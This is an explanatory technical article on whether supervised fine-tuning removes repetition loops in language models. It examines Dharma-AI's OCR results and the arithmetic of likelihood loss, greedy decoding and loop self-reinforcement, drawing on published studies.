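# Does supervised fine-tuning reduce repetition loops and other failures its loss does not target?

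## Fine-tuning, repetition loops and the claim in question

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adapts a language model to a task by training it further on example prompts and answers. Developers use it to teach a model a format, a language or a skill, and it usually works well. But fine-tuned models can still fail in ways that look nothing like their training examples. In a repetition loop, for example, the model repeats the same span of text, usually until the software stops it.

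*DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, April 2026) describes a set of models for optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of pages into text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made these models more accurate but did not reliably eliminate repetition loops. The researchers' employer, Dharma-AI, later guessed in *Direct Preference Optimization Beyond Chatbots* that this is because SFT scores a model one token at a time, while a loop is a fault of the whole output.

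### From probabilities to text

Given some text, a language model computes how probable each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary is as the next one. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the words "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, the software picks one of these, appends it and runs the model again on the longer text. If it picks "all", the model next runs on "So long and thanks for all". The model's output thus becomes part of its input, and the ordinary procedure never revises earlier tokens.

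A model stops writing when the software picks a special end token. That may never happen, so the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka also recommends a maximum length in his guide to loops. The whole text a model produces in reply to one prompt is called a completion.

Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it picks "all" in the example, and the same prompt always produces the same completion. Jurafsky and Martin warn that greedy text tends to be generic and repetitive. The alternative is to draw tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, which would produce "that" about one time in twelve.

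Temperature adjusts how random the draw is. The model computes a score for each token, and the software divides these scores by the temperature before converting them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the scores. At 0.5, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and the probability of "that" falls to 0.02. At 0.1, "all" has a probability of 0.95, and the result is close to greedy decoding, which people call a temperature of zero. At 10, the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27.

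Top-p sampling deals with a different problem. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens that hardly fit the context, and although each is improbable, sampling picks one of them often enough to derail a text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) proposed keeping only the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least some threshold p. With p at 0.9, "all" and "the" reach only 0.77, so "your" stays in too and brings the total to 0.92. The software drops "that" and scales the other three probabilities up to 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16 before it draws a token.

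### Where the probabilities come from

Most of what a model can do comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually follows. If the text continues with "all", to which the model gave a probability of 0.44, the loss is 0.82. If it continues with "that" instead, the loss is 2.53. The training program then adjusts the model's weights slightly to lower the loss.

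SFT applies the same loss to a much smaller and more carefully chosen collection of prompts and answers. A prompt might be an instruction to translate "When does the flight arrive?" into Chinese, and the answer is then the Chinese sentence. For Dharma-AI the prompt contains the image of a page, and the answer is its transcription in a fixed format, with separate fields for the header, the margin, the footer and the main text. For a prompt x and an answer made of the tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

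L = −log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

where P(y₂ | x, y₁), for example, is the probability that the model gives to the second token after the prompt and the first token. This is the likelihood loss, which many papers call cross-entropy or negative log-likelihood.

Every term in that sum conditions on the example's own earlier tokens. Suppose that after "So long and thanks for" the model gives the highest probability to "the", while the example has "all". The program records the loss on "all" and continues from "So long and thanks for all", so the model never has to continue from "So long and thanks for the", the text that greedy decoding would have produced. Researchers call this teacher forcing. In use, the model conditions on its own earlier output instead, and Raschka points out that one weak choice can lead to a context that training rarely covered.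 This mismatch is usually called exposure bias.

Much of the evidence on loops involves other kinds of training as well:

- Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes pairs of completions of the same prompt, one marked as chosen and one as rejected, and raises the probability of the chosen one relative to the rejected one, measured against a fixed reference model.
- Reinforcement learning has the model write completions, scores them with a reward and makes the high-scoring ones more probable.
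- Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one.
- LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, makes fine-tuning cheaper by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones.

These overlap in practice. Cardoso and colleagues used three larger models (Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to write their example transcriptions, so their SFT was also a form of distillation. People checked a sample of the transcriptions. They ran SFT both with LoRA and on all the weights, and followed it with a DPO stage.

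### What a loop looks like, and what it costs

On a page of Brazilian court notices from November 2004, a model's output got past the two heading lines and then went on like this:

```
São Paulo, 74 (217) - 229
--
São Paulo, 74 (217) - 229
--
```

The line looks like the gazette's volume, issue and page number, so it probably belongs on the page once. Other loops that Cardoso and colleagues print also begin with text that could plausibly be on the page. In the output for a medical article on antibiotics, the last row of a table began with the figures 2 and 1, then alternated "2 | 1 | 2 | 1" without end. In the output for a table of contents, the dots between a chapter title and its page number never stopped.

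A loop leaves the user without the rest of the page. It also wastes the operator's computing time, because the model keeps generating until it reaches the length limit. Cardoso and colleagues measured this by running Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open model that reads images, on three collections of documents. They used a temperature of zero, at most 30 requests at a time and a limit of 8,192 tokens per completion. They then estimated how long each run would have taken if looping requests had lasted as long as the average normal one. The worst run took 7.3 minutes, and the estimate was 4.2 minutes, or 42% less. For the other two runs, the estimated reductions were about 10% and under 4%.

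The 42% is probably a poor estimate for a busy service. In that run, the healthy requests had all finished nearly three minutes before the end, and the machine spent the remaining time on loops alone. A service with a queue would have used the spare capacity for new pages. Loops do still take capacity from other requests, because a request uses more memory as it grows, so a very long completion leaves room for fewer requests alongside it. Healthy requests took between 15% and 71% longer on average, depending on the collection, while a loop was running. Some of that gap may be due to timing, since a request that is slow for its own reasons is more likely to overlap with a loop.

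Operators can handle loops with software that detects repeated text, stops the request and tries again. Under greedy decoding, a plain retry would reproduce the same loop, so the software has to switch to another model or decoding setting. A repetition penalty lowers the probability of tokens that have already appeared, but it can also suppress repetition that belongs in a document. Raschka notes that strong penalties can damage quoted text and structured output with recurring field names. A financial table may also need the same figure twenty times.

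Repetition loops were a problem in text generation before they were one in OCR. In 2019 Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large, then among the best language models, the opening of a news story about unicorns in the Andes. They decoded with beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations (32 in this case) and looks for the most probable text overall. The output soon repeated "Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México" over and over. They called such failures degeneration, a term they also used for bland and incoherent text, though later papers often use it for loops alone. Their remedy, top-p sampling, changed how tokens were picked without changing the model.

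They also expected less trouble in tasks like translation and summarization, where the input limits what the output can be. OCR models still loop, even though a page has essentially one correct transcription, which by that reasoning should make OCR about the safest task. This is one reason to look at how OCR models were trained as well as how they decode.

### The claim and its three parts

Cardoso and the three co-authors all work for Dharma-AI, which makes the DharmaOCR models, so they have an interest in its training method looking good. The company has put the smaller model and the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, so outsiders can check at least part of the work.

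Cardoso and colleagues make a modest claim in the paper. They write that models can still loop after SFT, that likelihood training alone does not consistently remove the behaviour, and that they added DPO mainly for this reason. Dharma-AI goes further in an article that appeared on the company's Hugging Face blog and was circulating by June 4, 2026. It writes that the SFT objective "has no term that penalizes repetition loops" and that capability and degeneration resistance "can move independently". The company calls it an open question why SFT seems to reach a ceiling and names loss granularity as the "leading conjecture", but cites nobody else who holds it.

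The claim that loop frequency and transcription quality move independently rests on one of the five models, whose loops became more frequent after SFT even as its transcriptions improved. Dharma-AI first calls this result a single data point and warns against treating it as proof of a mechanism, but later in the article says it "confirms the mechanism more directly than any of the others". The earlier reading is safer, and the company also concedes that its after-the-fact analysis cannot establish causality.

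The claim combines three statements, and each needs a different kind of evidence. The first, that the likelihood loss does not penalise loops, is about a formula, so it can largely be checked with algebra. It may matter less than it seems, because a loss with no term for loops could still make them rarer as a side effect. Probabilities add up to one, so when training raises the probability of the right next token, it lowers the total probability of the others. Loops did become rarer after SFT in four of Dharma-AI's five models.

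Testing whether task skill and resistance to loops can diverge requires measuring a task score and a loop rate before and after fine-tuning. The loop rate is the share of completions that a stated detector marks as loops. A single well-measured case would show that the two can diverge, but anyone who trains models will care more about how often this happens and under what conditions.

The claim that loss granularity explains the remaining loops is the hardest to test. Loss granularity is the unit of output that a training loss scores, either a token or a whole completion. A clean test would change only that unit, but Dharma-AI's comparison of SFT with DPO changed several other things too. The DPO stage added training on top of SFT. It used text that fine-tuned models wrote, while SFT used only reference transcriptions, and it marked some completions, including loops, as wrong. Any of these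 differences might explain the drop in loops, whatever the unit of the loss.

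## What the likelihood loss charges for a loop

The likelihood loss has no term for loops, as Dharma-AI points out, but it has none for misspellings either, and fine-tuning on well-spelled text still reduces them. Dharma-AI also makes the stronger claim that SFT evaluates each prediction "in isolation" and so never penalises a loop as a failure of the whole completion. That claim is wrong because of the chain rule of probability.

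### The token losses add up to a loss on the completion

By the chain rule, the probability of a sequence is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which is the SFT loss with its sign reversed. For a prompt x and a whole answer y, the loss is therefore

L = −log P(y | x)

Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The token losses are 0.693, 0.223 and 0.105, which add up to 1.022. The model's probability for the whole answer is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36, and −ln 0.36 is also 1.022. Scoring only the complete answer by its log-probability would therefore give the same loss and the same changes to the weights.

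It is standard to treat the sum of token losses as a loss on the whole sequence. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019) defines cross-entropy in both token and whole-sequence form, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) treats minimizing the summed token losses as maximum likelihood estimation over entire sequences.

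The probabilities of all possible completions sum to one, as those of next tokens do, so raising the probability of the example answers lowers the total for everything else, including loops. Averaged over the data, the loss equals the entropy of the data, which no model can change, plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between the data and the model. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the model gives every completion the probability it has in the data. If the data contain no loops, a model that gives loops some probability has not reached the minimum. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, SFT would therefore remove loops from sampled text.

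### A 1% loop rate costs about 0.01

Suppose a model is perfect except that a fraction e of its completions are loops that never occur in the data. Real answers make up the other 1 − e, so the model gives each of them 1 − e times its true probability. This raises the loss on every answer by −ln(1 − e) nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

| Share of completions that loop | Extra loss per completion (nats) | Extra loss per token, at 1,000 tokens |
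|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.00100 | 0.000001 |
| 1% | 0.01005 | 0.00001 |
| 16.13% | 0.176 | 0.00018 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.00069 |

Cardoso and colleagues measured the 16.13% loop rate for gemma-3-4b-it, which looped most often of their five models after SFT. The formula applies to completions sampled at a temperature of 1, so that row shows how much looping would add to the loss if the model looped that often at that temperature.

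These penalties are very small. Suppose a page has one smudged digit, and the model gives the correct reading a probability of 0.5. That token adds 0.693 nats to the loss, as much as looping on half of all pages would. A developer would reject a model that looped that often but might never notice the digit.

The likelihood loss penalizes a loop only slightly because it penalizes only the first step into it. A loop usually starts from good text, like the gazette line that belongs on the page once. Where the training example continues with different text, the model gives a little probability to repeating the line instead, which slightly raises the loss on that token. What the model would do on the second or the five-hundredth repeat adds nothing to the loss, because the example doesn't contain those repeats.

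Developers usually monitor training through the validation loss, the average loss per token on held-out examples. A 1% loop rate adds about 0.01 nats to the loss on a 1,000-token answer, which changes the validation loss in the fifth decimal place. Braverman and colleagues list a perplexity of 23.7 for GPT-2 on ordinary web text. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss per token, so the loss is about 3.17 nats per token, or 3,170 nats over 1,000 tokens, and the loops add about one part in 300,000 to that. In OCR, the page determines most of the text, so the total loss is lower and loops make up a larger share of it. Even there, one extra smudged digit in every 69 pages would move the validation loss as much as a 1% loop rate, and two random samples of pages could easily differ by more than that.

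Compressed models show the same problem in practice. In *FOCUS & RePAIR* (2026), Lee, Park and colleagues removed parts of a Llama model and then fine-tuned the rest. Under top-p sampling, 5.9% of the original model's outputs were repetitive, compared with 12.4% or 15.4% for the smaller models, depending on which parts were removed. They warn that pruning can increase loops even when perplexity and task accuracy hardly change. The formula suggests why perplexity changes so little. With 200 generated tokens per output, the additional loops would add at most about 0.0005 nats per token to the loss, which would raise a perplexity of 10 to about 10.005.

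### What the model does after a wrong token

Suppose the only correct answer to a prompt is "A B C". Two models always start with "A", then give "B" a probability of 0.99 and a second "A" a probability of 0.01. After "B", both always finish correctly. They have the same loss on this example, −ln 0.99, or about 0.01005.

The models differ only after "A A", which never occurs in training, so their likelihood loss is the same. After "A A", one model gives "B" a probability of 0.99 and usually finishes with "A A B C", a small slip. The other gives another "A" a probability of 0.999 each time, so it writes about a thousand more on average before it moves on. Which model a developer gets depends on how the network generalises to text it was not trained on.

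This is the simplest form of exposure bias, the mismatch between training and use. Chiang and Chen (2021), in *Relating Neural Text Degeneration to Exposure Bias*, tested whether exposure bias contributes to loops in GPT-2. They reasoned that if it does, the model should make mistakes before it starts to loop, and these should be serious enough to put it in a state that real text does not produce.

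Researchers gave GPT-2 the first 50 tokens of web passages and let it continue with greedy decoding. About 93% of the outputs ended in loops. The researchers then took 50 random outputs, cut each off before the repeating sentence first appeared, and compared it by eye with the real continuation. They could pick out the generated text 78% of the time, so something had often gone wrong before the loop. They also took GPT-2's hidden states, the vectors that the network computes at each token, and counted how many states from real passages lay near each one. Starting about ten tokens before the first repeat, generated text had fewer such neighbours than real text at the same position.

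Chiang and Chen conclude that exposure bias is likely a partial cause of loops. Their evidence supports little more than that, because both of their conditions are necessary for exposure bias but neither is sufficient. Greedy text could look odd before a loop for some other reason. Continuing its own text is also not enough to make GPT-2 loop, since the model does this under sampling too, and fewer than 1% of their sampled outputs looped.

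Researchers also disagree about how much harm exposure bias does in general. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) reports that removing the mismatch between training and use brought only limited gains. It also reports that the model's performance gap did not widen as the text it had to continue grew longer, though it should have if errors accumulated. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) defines the effect in terms of imitation learning, the study of how a learner copies an expert, and finds that errors do accumulate in models trained with teacher forcing.

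*Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (2020) separates the two situations more directly. On real text, a likelihood-trained model's loss stayed roughly level as sequences grew longer. When the model wrote its own text, human ratings on a scale of 1 to 4 fell markedly for long outputs, while ratings for a model trained with a different method, GOLD, stayed fairly stable. This seems hard to explain without some accumulation of errors. The results may still be compatible with the 2019 findings, because most small mistakes could be harmless while a few are disastrous, and a 1% loop rate would barely change a measure averaged over all outputs.

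Accumulated errors do not have to lead to loops, either. Braverman and colleagues measured the entropy of GPT-2's next-word predictions, which is higher when the model spreads probability over more words. On real text, the entropy was equivalent to a choice among about 23.7 equally likely words. On text sampled from GPT-2 itself, that number rose to 61.2. The sampled text was drifting towards incoherence, whereas a model in a loop usually gives one next word a very high probability.

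Larger models have the same problem. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, tested models with up to about 70 billion parameters, most of them base models, which have had no instruction tuning. On Wikipedia articles and stories, the gap between a model's entropy on its own text and its loss on human text hardly shrank as model size increased. At the rate they consider typical, cutting the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. The gap shrank faster on code. They suspect that rare tokens cause the gap, because a model has to give some probability to a huge number of them. It eventually samples one that it rarely saw in training, and the text that follows becomes less coherent.

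Instruction tuning lowered entropy and raised the loss on human text, and the largest models went from too much entropy to too little. Cao and colleagues associate too much entropy with incoherent text and too little with repetitive text, so fine-tuning may stop a model from rambling but make it more likely to loop. However, instruction tuning can involve more than SFT, and their entropy measurements do not count loops.

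### Harmless variants cost as much as loops

The model that writes "A A B C" and the one that writes a thousand A's have the same loss because the formula only measures how much probability the real answers get, not how the model distributes the rest. In OCR, some of the remaining probability goes to versions of the page that few people would object to, such as one with a different kind of dash or an extra space.

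Validation loss can therefore be misleading for choosing between models. Suppose the reference transcriptions always use one style of spacing. Model A writes 30% of its pages with different spacing and never loops. Model B always gets the spacing right but loops on 16% of its pages. If they are otherwise perfect, A's extra loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.357 nats per page, and B's is 0.174, so a developer who chose the model with the lower validation loss would choose the one that loops.

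Cao and colleagues describe log loss as a measure of coverage, because a model has to give probability to as much of the reference text as possible to score well. If the model gives a real answer a probability of one in a million, the loss on that answer is 13.8 nats, and at a probability of zero the loss is infinite. Putting a little probability on bad text, by contrast, raises the loss only slightly, as the table shows. A model that is unsure which of many answers is right therefore scores better by spreading its probability widely, even if some of it goes to bad text.

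Lee and colleagues make a similar point about distillation, where a smaller model learns to match a larger one's probabilities. The usual loss weights each token by the probability the larger model gives it, so tokens with a probability near zero get almost no direct weight. A smaller model that cannot match every detail may put some probability on those tokens. The loss penalizes this only indirectly, because it leaves less probability for the tokens with more weight.

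Braverman and colleagues also use the fact that a small share of bad text adds little to the loss, in one step of a proof. They mix a small share ε of completely random sequences into an accurate model, which keeps the probability of every sequence above a minimum. For texts of T tokens, this adds only about ε/T to the loss per token. They then show that, in the worst case, even a small excess loss per token does little to constrain the entropy of the text that the model generates.

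### When a low loss does rule out loops

A model's excess loss, meaning its loss above the minimum that a perfect model would reach, also limits how often it can loop. If the data contain no loops, a model that loops in a share e of its sampled completions has an excess loss of at least −ln(1 − e) nats per completion, whatever else is wrong with it. So if the excess loss is K nats per completion, the loop rate is at most 1 − exp(−K).

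This bound limits loops to 1% of completions when the excess is 0.01 nats per completion, and to 63% when it is 1 nat. A model with an excess of 0.01 nats per token has an excess of 10 nats over a 1,000-token answer, which raises the limit to 99.995%, too high to be useful. For the bound to guarantee that fewer than 1% of answers of that length loop, the excess would have to average less than about 0.00001 nats per token. Developers also can't calculate the excess from the validation loss, because nobody knows the minimum possible loss on real documents.

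Foster and colleagues study when a model trained this way can be trusted over a long sequence. They consider a learner that copies an expert's actions from recordings. For a language model, the expert is whoever wrote the examples, and each token is an action. Older theory suggested that the harm from errors could grow with the square of the sequence length, because one mistake can put the learner in an unfamiliar situation for all the remaining steps. Foster and colleagues show that the logarithmic loss avoids this quadratic growth under certain conditions.

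Their result for an expert who always gives the same answer is

J(expert) − J(learner) ≤ 4R · D²

where J is the average total reward, R is the largest total reward possible, and D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how far apart the learner's and the expert's distributions over whole sequences are. To apply this to loops, give a completion a reward of 1 if it does not loop and 0 if it does. R is then 1. If the expert never loops, the left side is the learner's loop rate, so the loop rate is at most 4D². In the example of a perfect model with 1% loops, D² is 2 − 2√0.99, or about 0.01, and the theorem gives a limit of 4%.

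The length of the text does not appear in this formula, or directly in the paper's limit on D² after training. That limit is 2 ln(N/δ)/n, where n is the number of examples, N is the number of candidate models, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. It does not give useful numbers for a real network, because a model with billions of weights has far too many possible settings for tens of thousands of pages to narrow down. But the result does show that teacher forcing does not by itself make errors grow rapidly as answers get longer.

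The main condition is that one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly. Foster and colleagues met this condition in their experiments by giving the learner the same kind of network as the expert. With a simulated walking figure and an Atari game, the learner did not fall noticeably further behind the expert as episodes got longer. In a text task that required closing brackets in the right order, it fell further behind as the sequences got longer. They attribute this to the task, because longer bracket sequences need a more complex model.

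In ordinary SFT the condition may well fail. For example, the smaller OCR models of Cardoso and colleagues learned from transcriptions by much larger models, and they may not be able to reproduce every page exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi and Block, 2025) studies this situation by comparing the model that training finds with the best one available. It shows that next-token prediction with the logarithmic loss can do worse by a factor that grows with the length of the sequence. In the worst case, any objective in the style of next-token prediction has this problem, with a factor at least proportional to the length. Other ways of learning could in principle keep the factor constant, though possibly with much more computation.

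This result is the best theoretical support for Dharma-AI's suspicion of token-by-token training. It does not support the argument that SFT fails because it never scores the completion as a whole. The log-probability of the whole completion is the same objective as the token-by-token loss, so training on it would have the same limit. The result also describes the worst case for errors in general, and errors may be much less severe on real documents.

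Foster and colleagues give another reason to look beyond recorded examples. They construct a two-step task in which the expert's first action is very hard to copy, but a mistake there is easy to correct at the second step. A learner that only sees recordings needs a great many of them, while one that can act and ask the expert what to do next soon learns to correct its mistakes without mastering the first step. The researchers call the example somewhat contrived, but it fits the "A A" case rather well, since the model could learn to move on after an accidental repeat if its training included one.

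### A perfect model can loop under greedy decoding

The arithmetic so far assumes sampling from the model's probabilities at a temperature of 1. The decoder the operator later uses affects the loop rate but not the likelihood loss.

Suppose the writers of a set of worked solutions often repeat themselves. Each time they state a step, they restate it with probability 0.6 and move on with probability 0.4, no matter how many times they have already stated it. A model that learns these probabilities exactly has zero excess loss, and further training on this data cannot improve it.

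When the software samples from this model, it moves on immediately 40% of the time, restates the step once 24% of the time, and restates it twice 14.4% of the time. The average number of restatements is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, the same as in the data. Ten or more occur in about 0.6% of cases. Under greedy decoding, the software always chooses the more probable option, which is restating the step (0.6) rather than moving on (0.4), so it repeats the step until it reaches the length limit.

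Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at every step and still produces an extremely improbable completion. The most probable completion moves on at once and has a probability of 0.4, while a hundred restatements in a row have a probability of about 6.5 × 10⁻²³. In this example, the model assigns exactly the right probability to the whole completion, and the loop comes from the decoder choosing one token at a time.

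Between ordinary sampling and greedy decoding, lower temperatures produce longer loops. At temperature τ, the average number of restatements is 1.5^(1/τ), which is 2.25 at a temperature of 0.5, about 5 at 0.25 and about 58 at 0.1. Top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9 keeps both options, so it changes nothing. With a threshold of 0.6 or less, it keeps only the restatement, so the model loops forever even though it is nominally sampling.

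The example assumes that the probability of another restatement stays at 0.6. If the writers never restated a step more than twice, and the model had learned to count restatements, that probability would drop after the second one and greedy decoding would move on. Real models may lose count, which could explain the endless dots in Cardoso and colleagues' table of contents. Suppose a line has 40 dots and the model cannot tell how many it has already written. Another dot follows 39 of the 40, so the loss is lowest when the model gives another dot a probability of 0.975 each time. Greedy decoding will then never reach the page number.

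In *Neural Text deGeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, the best-known criticism of likelihood training, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) argue that the objective itself is at fault. They say that it trains the model to predict the next token rather than to generate sequences, so small errors accumulate. They also say that it fits the entire distribution and gives little weight to which token ranks first, which is all that greedy decoding depends on. They found that 43% of the n-grams (short runs of words) in a model's greedy continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text.

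Welleck and colleagues found excess repetition even when the model was reading human text and only had to predict the next word. Its top choice had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next word. They take results like these as evidence that the model gives repetition too much probability. But a perfect model could show the same gap. In the worked solutions, the top choice after every statement is to restate it, so the top choice repeats 100% of the time while the data repeat 60% of the time, even though the model's probabilities are exactly right.

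Their intervention, which added a penalty on repeated tokens to the loss, is better evidence. It made greedy text less repetitive, so a different loss can make a model safer for greedy decoding. But this does not show that likelihood training had learned the wrong probabilities, since lowering a correct probability of 0.6 to below 0.5 would also stop the loop.

One way to separate the two explanations is to keep the model fixed and change only the decoder. Chiang and Chen report loops in about 93% of GPT-2's greedy outputs and fewer than 1% of its sampled ones. If the sampled figure is close to the probability GPT-2 gives to loops, removing all of them would lower its loss by at most about 0.01 nats per passage. More likelihood training could achieve that reduction and still leave most of the greedy loops in place.

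## How a loop starts and why it continues

Greedy decoding enters a loop when the model gives the token that starts a repeat a higher probability than the token that moves on. In the worked-solutions example, the model learned this ranking from writers who restated themselves more often than not. But a model can also rank the tokens this way when the writers usually moved on.

### When moving on is hard to learn

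*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) proves a small result about this. Suppose the training text contains n equally common situations, each with its own correct next step. In every situation, the writer takes the correct step with probability 1 − p and an easy step, such as restating a known fact, with probability p. The learner cannot distinguish the situations, so it has to use the same probabilities in all of them. It then minimizes its likelihood loss by assigning probability p to the easy step and (1 − p)/n to each of the n correct steps.

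With p = 0.3, the writer restates 30% of the time and moves on 70% of the time. The learner can't tell which of n = 5 candidate steps comes next, so it splits the 0.7 among them and gives each 0.14, while restating keeps its 0.3. Greedy decoding picks the most probable option, so it would move on with the writer's probabilities but restates with the learner's. If the learner is just as unsure after each restatement, it keeps restating indefinitely. Three candidates are enough to cause this when p = 0.3, since each gets only about 0.23.

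The proof is short. Write q₀ for the learner's probability of the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the others. The average loss is

−p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) · (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

The weights in front of the logarithms add up to one, so the expression is smallest when each probability equals its weight.

The loss heavily penalizes the learner for failing to recognise which situation it is in. Each time it has to choose, its loss is 0.7 × ln 5, or 1.13 nats, higher than that of a learner that recognises each situation. A 1% loop rate adds only about 0.01 nats per completion. But restating already has the right probability, so training can reduce the loss only by teaching the learner which step is correct. If the learner can't work that out, more training of the same kind leaves the loop in place.

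Pipis and colleagues then trained small models on a puzzle whose difficulty they could control. The puzzle has a start point, a junction and five paths leading from the junction to different ends. The prompt lists the connections and names the start and the target. In the training examples, a walk takes the next correct step with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Most points have only one connection leading onwards, so the next step is easy to learn. But at the junction, the model has to work out which of the five paths ends at the target.

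The results below come from the current version of the paper. After a reader noticed that the training code failed to mask padding tokens, the filler that brings examples to equal length, the researchers retrained the affected models. Retraining changed some details but not their main conclusions.

With paths four steps long, a model with about 85 million weights never learned which path to take at the junction. Under greedy decoding, it often moved back and forth between the start and the junction, and it reached the target in only 5.5% of puzzles, compared with the 20% expected from guessing a path at random. With paths two steps long, the same kind of model learned which path to take, rarely looped and almost always reached the target.

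The network failed to learn the long puzzle even though it was large enough to represent the solution. A network can also fail because it is too small. On a version of the short puzzle with more labels, a 12-layer model never returned from the junction to the start under greedy decoding. A two-layer model returned about 10 times per puzzle on average, and a one-layer model about 53 times.

A real model seems to behave similarly. OpenThinker3-1.5B is a small reasoning model that writes out long working before it answers. Its developers trained it on the outputs of the larger QwQ-32B. On a competition problem about sorting letters into pairs, it kept restating that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order until it ran out of tokens. Pipis and colleagues cut the text off just before this loop and sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5, as the judge,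 found a useful insight in 34 of the larger model's continuations and in one of the smaller model's. This fits the theory, although nobody can list all the steps the small model might have confused.

The same kind of choice may arise in OCR, where a model that cannot read the next line of a page can still copy the previous one. Pipis and colleagues did not test this, but it would explain why models loop even on a task with essentially one right answer.

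### Small errors that recur

A model can also loop when no step is hard to learn. In another version of the puzzle, the training walk picks one of the five paths at random and follows it to the end. If that is the wrong end, the walk returns to the start and picks again. A perfect model would give each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were off by about 0.05 either way, but with sampling it still reached the target about 99% of the time.

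Under greedy decoding, the model reached the target only 44% of the time and took its most frequent path about 12 times per puzzle. Its small errors were correlated across visits, with the same option ranking first on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. Copying its last choice does not seem to fully explain this, because the second-ranked option, which greedy decoding never picks, also stayed the same 60% of the time.

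Pipis and colleagues removed these loops by changing the training walks. After the first visit to the junction, they subtracted 0.1 from the probability of every path already tried and divided the amount removed among the untried ones. After one failed attempt, the tried path has a probability of 0.1 and each of the other four has 0.225. Errors of 0.05 are too small to make the tried path more likely than an untried one. The model trained on these walks never revisited a path under greedy decoding, and it solved every puzzle.

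The training used the ordinary next-token loss throughout, so token-by-token training can remove greedy loops if the examples include what to do after a failed attempt. But the experimenters were working with a graph, where they knew exactly which steps were repeats. It is much harder to tell which repeats in real text are mistakes.

A model can loop even when its training text favours the correct step. In a puzzle with ten paths, the training walk chose the correct path half the time and each of four wrong ones 12.5% of the time. A model that cannot identify the correct path but recognises the wrong one it has just tried should give that path a probability of 12.5% and spread the remaining 87.5% over the other nine, or about 9.7% each. The path that has just failed is then the most probable choice. The trained model did loop heavily under greedy decoding, with about 17 visits to its most-visited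 path, and it solved 15% of the puzzles. At a temperature of 1, it solved about 80%.

### Each repeat makes the next more likely

In real loops, the model usually assigns a higher probability to the repeated text as the loop continues. Xu, Liu and colleagues called this self-reinforcement in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022). In one of their examples, a greedy continuation of an article about a lunar crater gets stuck repeating the sentence "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands". The probability of the word "located" rose with almost every repetition.

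For most of their measurements, the researchers repeated a sentence by hand and measured the probability the model assigned to the next repeat, so the effect occurs even when the model didn't write the sentence. Sentences that were more probable at the start ended up with higher repeat probabilities. Greedy decoding tends to produce such sentences, so its output is especially prone to repetition.

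More recent models do the same. In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) gave eleven instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters passages repeated up to 200 times. They report log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of continuing the loop and the probability of leaving it. By the end of the repetitions, the typical value was between 6 and 18, depending on the model. At 6, the chance of leaving at a given token is about 1 in 400, and at 18 it is about 1 in 66 million.

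A very small amount of repetitive training data may be enough to make a model more likely to repeat a step the more often it has already done so. In the hard puzzle, Pipis and colleagues replaced 0.1% of the training walks with ones that only go back and forth between the start and the junction. Without these walks, the probability of jumping back from the junction stayed near 0.3, however often the model had already jumped back. With them, it climbed towards 1 in most greedy outputs. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns rose from about 6 to about 34.

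A model that fitted this data perfectly would do the same. An ordinary walk goes from the start to the junction and back with a probability of 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, so it makes six such rounds in a row with a probability of about 1 in 12,000. Looping walks always make these rounds, and 1 in 1,000 walks is a looping walk. A walk that has made six rounds is therefore probably a looping one. The correct probability of jumping back is 0.30 on the first visit to the junction, 0.60 after four rounds and 0.96 after six.

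Pretraining text surely contains some pages that repeat the same line hundreds of times, and Pipis and colleagues suggest these pages as one possible source of self-reinforcement. If so, self-reinforcement is partly a correct inference from the data, and the likelihood loss would reward it. But something has to start the loop. When the researchers added looping walks to the training data that discouraged revisits, greedy decoding still produced no loops.

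Even a stronger model can loop because of the text it is continuing. On another problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B first kept returning to a contradiction and later got stuck repeating a short list of sums. QwQ-32B escaped every time it took over at the contradiction, but all five of its greedy continuations from the sums looped.

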